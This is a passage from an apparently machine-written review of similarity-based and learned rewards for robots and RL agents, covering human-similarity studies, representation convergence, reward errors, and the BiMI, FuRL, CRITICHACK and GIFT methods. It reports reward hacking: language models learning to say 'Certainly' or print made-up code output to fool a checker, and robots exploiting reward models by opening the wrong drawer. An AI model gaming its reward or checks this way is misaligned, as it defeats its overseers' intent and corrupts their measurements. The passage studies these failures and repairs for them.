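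The study recruited 400 people. Half rated how similar pairs of actions were on a scale from 0 to 100, with no purpose stated, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated individual actions, with 20 people for each of ten values: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity.

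The learning task was a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose from ten actions, drawn at random from a set of 25. Its reward was the average human rating of the action, plus a little noise. The agent had a table of similarities between the actions but not their descriptions, and it used the table as a kernel to predict the rewards of some actions from those of others. It then chose among the other 25 actions for another 1,000 rounds without further learning, so its predictions depended on how similar these actions were to the first 25.

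The similarity tables came from 20 language models, of which 16 were encoders and four were versions of GPT that rated each pair directly. Wynn and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well each model's table agreed with the human ratings. This correlation is 1 when both put all the pairs in the same order. They then correlated this agreement with the average reward that agents earned on the new actions. The last column covers agreement only on pairs of one familiar and one new action.

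| Human value | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, familiar–new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents earned more when their similarity judgments were closer to people's. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is the exception because it depends on each person's abilities. When they mixed increasing proportions of the human ratings into the models' tables, performance improved for every model. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, which could reflect other differences between the models.

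The same similarity ratings helped with nine values even though the raters had no particular purpose in mind, which is some evidence against the previous section's worry about fixed measures. But many of the values probably overlap (an honest action usually shows integrity too), so the test contains few conflicts like the one between art supplies and metal objects.

A control experiment shows that the benefit depends on the reward. Wynn and colleagues used the number of characters in each description as the reward instead of human values, and built a second kernel that treated descriptions of similar length as similar. On familiar actions, the length kernel averaged 80.4 when the reward was length, compared with 70.2 for the human kernel. When the reward was morality, the length kernel averaged 44.1 and the human kernel 80.0. Whether a reward changes gradually therefore depends on how the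 kernel measures distance.

Even the agent that used human ratings sometimes chose new actions rated below 50. It did so in only about 18 of the 1,000 rounds for morality, but in about 410 for compassion and about 398 for enjoyability. Some of these choices may have been unavoidable, since all ten actions on offer could have had low ratings.

### What the theory measures

The paper's theory explains why the familiar–new pairs matter most. In its simplest case, an agent has seen two actions with rewards y₁ and y₂. They have similarity p to each other, and a new action has similarity c to both. If each action's similarity to itself is 1, the predicted reward is

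c · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.6, and a person's similarity judgements give p = 0.5 and c = 0.6, so the prediction is 0.64. An encoder that underestimates c by 0.3 lowers the prediction to 0.32. Underestimating p by the same amount raises it to 0.80, which is half as large a shift.

But the theory measures error from the reward that the person's own similarity judgements predict, 0.64 in this case, not from the person's actual reward for the new action. If that actual reward is 0.2, the encoder that predicts 0.32 matches their similarity judgements less closely but is closer to what they want. The theory therefore supports using human-like similarity only to the extent that human similarity judgements predict human values.

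Neither the theory nor the experiment supports relying on surface similarity in itself. In simulations with artificial scores, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities by increasing amounts. Once the corruption passed a certain level, the agents that used similarity did worse than one that ignored it and learned about each action separately.

The 20 models' agreement with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-4o scored 0.36 and a later version of GPT-4 scored 0.30. The purpose of the training also seems to have mattered, since four encoders trained on paraphrases scored 0.26 to 0.32, while three built to match questions with answers scored 0.06 to 0.20. All these models are now old, and a later section covers tests of models from 2026.

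Wynn and colleagues also had nine large language models play the game directly by reading the descriptions and choosing actions. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1. There was little room for improvement, probably because these models had already learned much about moral judgements in training. The people in the study were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The agents learned average ratings, so the experiment does not test whether agents can learn one person's wishes.

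### Agreement between encoders

If encoders organise the world more as people do when they improve, they should also agree more with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, even when one network processes pictures and another processes text, which is known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. One way to test it is to count how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in two embeddings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original trend was clear on this measure but very weak on one that compares numerical similarities across the whole collection.

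In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that large networks can appear to agree for reasons unrelated to content. Longer embeddings raise some measures of agreement even when the data are unrelated. Researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers also have more chances to find a high score when the networks are deeper. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one collection, so that a photograph was no longer paired with its own caption, and measured how much agreement remained by chance.

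This correction removed most of the convergence measured across the whole collection. Agreement remained on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each embedding with the shortest possible set of links, then compared which pairs had a link. More capable models agreed more on this as well. But when You and colleagues also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. They gave each shared link the weight

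w = exp(−|log(D₁ / D₂)| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two embeddings and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths are 0.50 and 0.55, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, but less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01. The strict settings therefore penalise differences that might not matter to a robot.

Align-and-score uses neighbours to choose a match, and distances to set the threshold and the error bound. These results support using neighbours more than using distances. An engineer who switches between two capable encoders can expect many of the same matches, but should reset the threshold. The studies also compare models only with each other, so agreement doesn't show that a match is right. Two encoders could both place a paper ring next to a diamond ring.

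Bigger encoders can still make a large practical difference. For example, the simulated humanoid learned to kneel only when the largest CLIP model provided the reward. But that task has one visible goal, so success depends on recognising a pose rather than identifying which of several purposes the person has.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a further, theoretical reason to expect encoders and people to share concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, attributes it to John Wentworth. It holds that some compact summaries of the world, such as "tree", are so useful for prediction that many different kinds of mind will converge on them. *Alignment By Default* explains that a system with limited capacity cannot track every detail of its surroundings, so it benefits from keeping only the information that helps to predict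 things far away.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept is certain to be recoverable from another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it has two properties:

- Mediation: once Alice knows its value, neither observation tells her anything more about the other.
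- Redundancy: she can work out its value from either observation alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties. Two separate portions of the gas have the same temperature, so Alice can learn it from either one. Once she knows it, she can't learn anything more about the molecules in one portion from the detailed motion of those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable mediates between the observations, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. This follows because each observation contains the value of Alice's variable (redundancy), and everything the two observations have in common must pass through Bob's (mediation). They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee, and that the results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

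The guarantee holds only if the agents agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into separate observations, and some situations have no natural latent. It also covers only what Alice could calculate from Bob's variable, not which things are close together in Bob's embedding. An encoder could record exactly which objects people use for art and still place the paintbrush closer to the toothbrush than to the clay.

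A reader's comment on *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes a more basic objection. The essay discusses agents that have a model, which predicts what will happen, and a critic, which predicts how much reward it will bring. According to the comment, natural abstractions mainly shape the model, because they are patterns in the environment, which the model learns to predict. The critic learns to predict the reward signal, which need not follow the same patterns.

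The comment concedes that the critic inherits many of the model's concepts because it works with them. It also concedes that if the reward signal has a natural structure, the critic may learn it, although a single number carries much less information than a camera image. The essay suggests that "kindness" and "helpfulness" may be less natural concepts than "tree".

In align-and-score, the encoder plays a role like the model's. Even if it had excellent concepts of art supplies, painting supplies and metal objects, a demonstration with a metal paintbrush would fit all three. The objection therefore shows that the first premise doesn't follow from the third, even if the third is true. An encoder can group things as people do while a particular person's wishes change abruptly between neighbouring states.

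According to a reply to the comment, even a single number can provide a lot of information over long training if a capable judge assigns it across many varied situations. This could help a critic that receives millions of such judgements, but a robot that has watched someone pack a bag three times has much less to learn from.

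## What happens when an agent is trained on similarity

An agent in training learns to reach high-scoring states more often, so a reward's errors on those states matter much more than its errors elsewhere. The previous section's estimate of the average error from matching therefore doesn't apply to a robot that searches for the highest-scoring objects.

Suppose an untrained agent completes the task in one of every 1,000 attempts, and it receives the reward for every success but also for 2% of its failures. In 100,000 attempts, it is rewarded for 100 successes and 1,998 failures. The reward is correct for about 98% of all attempts, but only about 5% of the rewarded attempts are successes. Training makes all the rewarded behaviour more frequent, so it mostly reinforces behaviour that failed.

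The damage depends on how hard the agent searches for high scores (optimisation pressure). In Ma and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a larger search therefore often made results worse with several encoders.

### False matches and missed matches

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that a false match encourages the agent to keep returning to a state that doesn't achieve the task. A missed match does less harm as long as the agent still gets a reward for some other way of reaching the goal.

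One experiment compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards on a robot arm learning to move its hand to a target position. In one version, each failure had a fixed chance of earning the reward for success (a false positive). In the other, each success had a fixed chance of earning the reward for failure (a false negative). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. The comparison is somewhat uneven because most hand positions are failures, so the same rate produces many more false positives than false negatives.

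Lin and colleagues then removed false positives by rewarding the agent only when its camera image was identical to the goal image. This almost never happens, so during training they often replaced the goal image with one from a state the robot had reached. In a simulated rope-pushing task, the method did nearly as well as a reward based on the rope's true position. Agents rewarded for cosine similarity between learned embeddings did not learn the task to reasonable accuracy. Lin and colleagues say these agents exploited states that scored well without reaching the goal. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds. Exact matching also cannot transfer a reward from a paintbrush to modelling clay.

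Random errors are less harmful than this may suggest. If a reward randomly accepts 20% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, failures earn 0.2 on average and successes earn 0.8. The agent can still learn to prefer success, but it needs more attempts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates while training a language model to write code. The best average test score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.878 when half of the failures were accepted, and 0.896 when half of the successes were rejected. Each setting had essentially one random seed, so these results don't establish which kind of error is worse.

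Errors affect training differently when an agent can trigger them deliberately. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write code followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that accuracy then ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. They conclude from a survey of 58 studies that an agent's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

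An agent can exploit a frozen encoder's errors because the encoder always gives the same picture the same embedding. Once the agent finds a false match, it can return to that match.

### Similarity rewards in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards in three games that give few rewards of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of ladders, enemies and locked doors. In a Minigrid task, the agent must visit objects in several rooms in the right order. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers food, water and materials.

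Each agent followed a written list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The list for Montezuma's Revenge had 97 instructions. At each step, the agent received a reward based on the cosine similarity between the current instruction and what it had just done. Once these rewards added up to 2, the system moved on to the next instruction. An agent could therefore finish an instruction by collecting small rewards for behaviour that merely resembled it.

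One version of the reward, Pixl2R, used only the latest frame of the game, and the other, ELLM-, used the change over several frames. Both relied on CLIP, which Huang and colleagues had trained further on recordings of expert play paired with instructions. They used 80,000 pairs each for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

To test the encoders, they altered correct pairs so that the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction:

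- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, a known weakness of text embeddings.
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of one but not the other.
- They joined two instructions but kept only the first recording.

The altered pairs still received high similarity scores, even though the training had included pairs like them as examples of mismatches. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, but might earn a reward just for picking up the tool.

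During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, there were also many cases where the agent reached the goal without triggering the similarity reward. Huang and colleagues attribute these misses to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which look little like the pictures CLIP was trained on.

Averaged over the three games, agents trained with the Pixl2R version of the similarity reward scored 49% below DEIR, and those trained with the ELLM- version scored 41% below it. DEIR is a curiosity-driven method that rewards an agent for seeing new things and uses no instructions. In each game, neither version beat an agent that had only the game's own rewards, so the extra guidance either didn't help or hurt performance on these tasks.

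High accuracy on recordings did not prevent this. In Crafter, about 98% of the pairs the encoders accepted in a test were correct, yet the agents scored about half as much as the curious agent. Part of that gap arose instead because the fixed instructions did not cover events such as a zombie attack.

### Why false matches cost more

To separate false matches from other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with simulated rewards based on the player's exact position. They used the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and an agent driven by another curiosity method, RND. The speed column shows the area under the learning curve, where higher is better.

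| Rewards added to curiosity | Reached the exit | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct rewards for each instruction | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent with no instruction rewards missed every match but still did much better than the agents with false rewards. When the order of instructions did not matter, the agent kept trying to carry out the last one, walking left to the door, without first getting the key. Completing every instruction would have earned it the most reward, but it settled on a smaller reward that was easier to reach.

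Even with correct instruction rewards, an agent without curiosity learned more slowly than a curious agent without those rewards, because the curious agent had discovered a jump that skipped part of the route in the instructions.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat the added reward as an estimate of future reward and derive an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose if the estimate is wrong. The limit has two parts. One adds up the underestimates along the best possible route, and the other adds up the overestimates along the route the agent actually takes. Overestimates attract the agent to more overestimated states, so the second part can keep growing. If the estimate is too low everywhere, only the first part remains.

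The argument compares upper limits, so it doesn't prove that every false match does more harm than every missed one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with few rewards may overstate the harm, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

### Paying each instruction once

Their remedy, BiMI, makes the reward harder to collect. It pays at most once per instruction, and only if the similarity c reaches a threshold q. They set the threshold from examples of correct pairs, with the aim of recognising at least 90% of them. The reward also shrinks if an instruction appears to be fulfilled suspiciously often:

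reward = max(1 − p, 0) if c ≥ q, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the fraction of steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction seemed to be fulfilled. If "climb the ladder" passed the threshold at 30% of steps, completing it would earn a reward of 0.7.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
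| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. Players in Crafter have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the penalty for frequent rewards discouraged this. Giving the reward once, without the penalty, raised the Crafter score by 14%.

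In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI and curiosity together did much better than either alone. In Minigrid, the combination was barely better than curiosity alone, and in Crafter it was much worse. BiMI therefore reduces the damage from similarity rewards more reliably than it makes them useful.

*VLAW* (2026) applies a similar precaution to a vision-language model that judges videos of robots. When prompted directly for whether an attempt succeeded, the model classified too many failures as successes. Accepting only attempts that it gave a success probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a set of 40 hand-labelled attempts.

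### Correcting similarity with a success signal

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, adjust the similarity measure during training, whereas a threshold leaves it unchanged. They call similarity rewards "fuzzy" because the rewards capture roughly what a task involves but get details wrong. In one example, a simulated robot arm that had to open a door moved its gripper to where it would have been after opening the door and stayed there, without ever touching the handle.

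The experiments used ten simulated tasks in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward came from LIV, an image-text encoder built for robotics. Each figure below is an average over the ten tasks, with five training runs per task.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% |
| Success signal only | 37% |
| Success signal plus unadjusted similarity | 28% |
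| FuRL | 76% |

The similarity-only agents used Rocamonde and colleagues' method, which had taught a simulated humanoid to kneel. A humanoid that looks like it is kneeling usually is kneeling, but a robot arm can be in the right position to open a door while the door is still closed. Adding unadjusted similarity to the success signal lowered the success rate for opening the door from 50% to 0%, though it raised the rate for reaching a target from 60% to 80%.

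FuRL leaves the encoder frozen and trains a small network on top of each of its two embeddings. Whenever an image from a failed attempt scores too close to one from a successful attempt, or above it, training adjusts the networks by reducing

loss = max(0, score of failure − score of success + margin)

The same loss trains the networks to score later moments of a successful attempt above earlier ones. Until the agent first succeeds, the networks learn from the distance to a picture of the goal.

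An agent stuck beside the door may never succeed and so have no success to learn from, so Fu and colleagues train a second agent on the success signal alone and let the two take turns controlling the arm. When the similarity was unadjusted, taking turns raised the average success rate from 28% to 54%. Adjusting the similarity accounted for the rest of the improvement. No method solved the two tasks that involved grasping an object and then moving it.

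FuRL depends on a correct success signal, which a simulator can provide but a robot packing someone's bag does not have.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

More recent systems often replace cosine similarity with a trained judge, but an agent can exploit a judge too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

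Measuring the robot's success would reveal that failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one that is harder to spot. They trained robots with Robometer, the reward model from the first section. Robometer is a trained model that judges behavior rather than a distance measure, and in this study it estimated the probability that a robot had followed its instruction.

The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer further open and fails to open the middle one. They took a robot that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further in simulation over 5,040 attempts. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's exact measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

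| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs with Robometer and in all three with RoboReward-8B, a second trained judge, introduced in *RoboReward* (2026).

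The effect also appeared on a physical robot, which used the policies from simulation without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

Engineers usually check whether a reward model can tell successes from failures, and whether success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. On the original robot's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85.0% of the time. But a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 53.9% of the time, which is close to guessing. Most failures were of other kinds, such as barely moving a drawer, and successes outscored those 91.4% of the time. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, so the overall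 figure is

0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85.0%

Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

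A simple formula explains why both outcomes became more common. Engineers often penalise an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, each behaviour's new frequency is

new rate = old rate × exp(score / β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z is the total that makes the new rates sum to one. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

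In this invented example, β is 0.25 and every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score.

| Outcome | Old rate | Score | exp(score / 0.25) | Old rate × weight | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.20 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 0.68 |
| Wrong object | 0.10 | 0.9 | 36.6 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| Other failure | 0.70 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.10 |

The last column is each product divided by the total of the products, about 16.1. (The new rates add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Success more than triples, but wrong-object failures also more than double, even though the reward correctly ranks success first. Both replace other failures, which score much lower. When training pushes only weakly towards higher scores, any outcome that scores above the original average, 0.43 here, becomes more common. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared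 with 0.32 for all attempts.

More optimisation pressure would help in this example. With β at 0.05, success rises to 0.94 and wrong-object failures fall to 0.06. But if the reward were 0.9 for success and 1.0 for the wrong object, success would rise from 0.20 to 0.51 with β at 0.25, then fall to 0.21 with β at 0.05, while wrong-object failures would reach 0.79. An engineer who saw only the early increase in success could conclude that the reward was working.

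The formula only changes how often existing behaviours occur, but a robot can also learn new ones. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as an approximation when they retrain the robot's whole action-generating network. They also ran a more restricted experiment, in which the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different behaviour. The formula's predictions closely followed the changes measured in that experiment.

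That experiment included an actual similarity reward, LIV's cosine between the final picture and the instruction. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. Training with LIV raised the cosine in all four runs, but total successes fell from 81 to 16 in 256 attempts, and stacks of the blue cube rose from 72 to 177. Training on the true outcome raised success while the cosine fell. Training with LIV did not increase wrong-object failures in the drawer task or with a decoy that was almost red, so the problem depends on the scene as well as the reward.

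### Checking and repairing the reward

Engineers can use the same reasoning to check a reward before training. They record the original robot's attempts, label the outcomes and score each attempt with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a training run.

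The attempts that wrong-object failures could replace depended on the task. In the drawer task, they could replace any other attempt. In the stacking task, the original robot chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the target. Luo and colleagues tested three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine main studies, although the researchers made two of those predictions after training.

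The proposed repair for a reward that fails the check needs no labelled outcomes. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position and redraws the pictures, and Robometer scores them again. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the new pictures show it in its original position. In the drawer task, the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with the original Robometer scores.

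Simpler repairs did not work. One repair withheld the reward if the robot moved any other object, but 85 of the original robot's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Training more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures. A separate classifier trained on labelled successes and failures worked, but someone has to supply the labels.

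The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task was also tried on a physical robot. The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, and an instruction that makes clear which objects matter. "Pack what I need for art class" names no objects, so there would be no basis for deciding whether the simulator should put the clay back. The check also requires someone to think of the wrong outcome in advance. Without a separate label for attempts that opened the upper drawer, they would have counted as ordinary failures, and the average score for failures would have looked reassuringly low.

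## Matching by inferred purpose

Luo and colleagues' repair needs an instruction that makes clear which objects matter, but a person who packs a paintbrush in front of a robot gives none. GIFT, Amin and colleagues' system, infers a purpose from the demonstrations and uses it to match new objects to familiar ones. Their experiments are also the most direct test of matching by surface similarity, because all the methods they compared reuse a fixed reward and differ only in how they choose the match.

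### Three calls to a language model

GIFT uses GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, for three separate steps.

The first step infers the person's intent by comparing their demonstration with a reference trajectory in the same scene, such as the shortest path from start to finish. The model receives a table of measurements instead of pictures. Each measurement, such as the distance between two named objects at each moment, comes with a description of what it means. In an example from the prompt, the reference path brings a banana closer to a scalpel, while the person's path moves it away. The example answer is that the person wants to keep food at a safe distance from sharp tools. The comparison narrows down the explanations because, if both paths reach the same place, wanting to get there can't explain why the person's path differs.

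The model returns three possible motivations, listing the most likely first. In the second step, it groups the objects by a property they share and labels each group with a short question, such as "is this a fruit?" For a paintbrush and a sketchbook, the question might be "is this an art supply?"

In the third step, the model receives the names of the training objects, the names of the new objects, and its earlier answers. It matches each new object to a training object or labels it a "distractor", and several new objects can match the same training object. GIFT infers the intent once, then repeats the matching ten times and keeps the most common answer.

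Amin and colleagues describe the result as a similarity measure that depends on intent. In practice, the model just classifies the clay as an art supply or not. The paintbrush then mainly determines where the clay fits in the learned reward, much as Goodman's remark about superfluous similarity would suggest.

The reward is a weighted sum of measurements. Suppose the demonstrations have taught the robot

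R = nearness of paintbrush to bag − nearness of snack to bag

A new scene contains clay and a toothbrush, but no paintbrush or snack. GIFT's prompts define nearness as 0 when an object is missing, so under that definition every path scores 0. If the third step matches the clay to the paintbrush, the system uses the clay's position wherever the formula refers to the paintbrush. With the same weights, a path that brings the clay to a nearness of 0.9 now scores 0.9, while a path that packs the toothbrush still scores 0.

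### The simulated tests

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated robot arm on four tabletop tasks, two of which had alternative purposes.

| Task | Purpose | Alternative purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep liquids away from things that water can damage | – |
| Sweep up a spill | Move paper items away from the spill | – |
| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies | Pack reading material |
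| Store things in a drawer | Store valuables | Store electronics |

They drew on more than 50 objects and used different ones for training and testing. (The abstract counts all 50 as unseen, while the description of the experiments gives this as the total before the split.)

They compared GIFT with three other ways of choosing a match. Image similarity used the cosine between embeddings from DINO, a self-supervised encoder. Text similarity used the cosine between embeddings of object descriptions from BERT, an early language model. In the third, GPT-4o performed only the matching step, relying on common sense instead of the inferred intent.

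For each scene, every method scored 250 pairs of trajectories, and the researchers checked whether the trajectory the person would prefer got the higher score. A correct answer earned one point and a tie earned half a point, so guessing would give a win rate of 50%. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by about 7% in the mug and spill tasks. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the next best method had a 70% win rate, a 20% improvement could mean 90% or 84%.

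GIFT's advantage was largest in tasks where the researchers deliberately included misleading objects, such as the toothbrush and a broomstick. It made few false or missed matches on any kind of misleading object. Without the intent, GPT-4o missed many wanted objects. Amin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information about which objects were relevant.

### Why the tuned thresholds failed

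Each embedding method had two versions. One used a fixed threshold, set to the average similarity among the training objects. The other used the tuned threshold mentioned earlier, which gave the best F1 score on the test objects. F1 combines false and missed matches into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

Even the tuned versions made many errors on misleading objects, because no threshold can change how a measure ranks them. Choosing a threshold by F1 can also lead to more false matches. Suppose a test contains ten wanted and ten unwanted objects. A threshold that accepts everything makes ten correct matches and ten false ones, so its F1 is 20 / 30, or 0.67. A stricter threshold that accepts four wanted objects and nothing else scores only 8 / 14, or 0.57. The threshold with the best F1 may therefore not be the best for a robot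 whose false matches do serious harm. A stricter threshold might have reduced the false matches that Amin and colleagues report, while missing more wanted objects.

### Trials on a physical robot

Amin and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on a Franka robot arm, with intents inferred from demonstrations on the same arm. Each trial had four paths, each for a different unfamiliar object. The researchers turned the four paths' rewards into probabilities with the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning.

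The project page shows an object that each method chose:

| Matching method | Packing art supplies | Storing valuables |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Modelling clay | iPhone |
| Image similarity | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Text similarity | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| GPT-4o without the intent | Salt shaker | Hand sanitiser |

It also shows GIFT responding to the alternative purposes. GIFT packed a notebook instead of an art supply when the purpose was reading material, and stored a headset instead of a bracelet when the purpose was electronics.

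These choices were probabilistic. With four objects, random choice would pick each with probability 0.25. If the wanted object's path earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0, its probability would be 0.48. The published chart's axis is marked only up to 0.4, so GIFT's preference for the wanted object was probably modest. The exact probability means little because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Tripling them all would raise 0.48 to 0.87 without changing any of the matches. The trials are better evidence of which objects each method favours than of how reliably a robot would pack a bag.

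### What the comparison leaves open

The encoders, BERT from 2018 and DINO from 2021, were old by the time of the study, and BERT was not designed to give similar descriptions similar embeddings. Newer encoders might recognise that clay and paintbrushes are both art supplies, which would narrow GIFT's lead. The image method also used generated pictures instead of images from the robot's camera. The system averaged the embeddings of three generated pictures of each object. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd picture, but the result represents a typical object of that name instead of the one on the table.

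No encoder, however new, could serve two conflicting purposes with the same similarity scores. But the alternative purposes for the backpack probably came with different demonstrations. If one person packs a paintbrush and another packs a novel, a fixed measure can compare new objects with the paintbrush in one case and the novel in the other. The strictest test of a fixed measure uses the same demonstrated object for both purposes, such as the metal paintbrush that could be an art supply or a metal object.

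The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative about the role of intent, because the same model does the matching with and without it. But the version without intent had no information about which training objects the person wanted. Its prompt also contained an instruction to ignore any later mention of motivations, followed by repeated requests for matches based on them. Its poor results show that the model needed information about the person's purpose, but not that it needed a separate step to put that purpose into words. It might have done as well as the version with intent if it had seen the demonstrations and matched the objects directly.

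**GIFT receives objects as names.** The name "paper ring" includes the fact that makes the ring worthless. If a camera system labelled it "ring", GIFT would have good reason to match it to the diamond ring, since rings are often valuable. Likewise, the name "paintbrush" omits the fact that the bristles have dried solid. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions could be noisy and cause failures they did not explore. GIFT kept the advantage of informative names in the physical trials, which tested the choice of object rather than its recognition.

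The evidence about the rings is weaker than the evidence about the brushes. The main text places the paper ring near the diamond ring, but the plot's caption states the opposite and describes it as correct generalisation. Readers cannot tell from the plot which is right, because it labels the diamond ring, a laptop, a tablet and a phone, but no paper ring.

The project page repeats the main text's version and omits the contradictory caption. The robot trials partly support that version, since image similarity selected the paper ring. Text similarity selected the clock, which would be unexpected if the paper ring were its single best match, although several objects may have tied. The case against surface similarity does not depend on the rings, because the paintbrush plot labels the toothbrush, broomstick, clay and tablet, and its caption matches the text.

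### Checking the inferred intent

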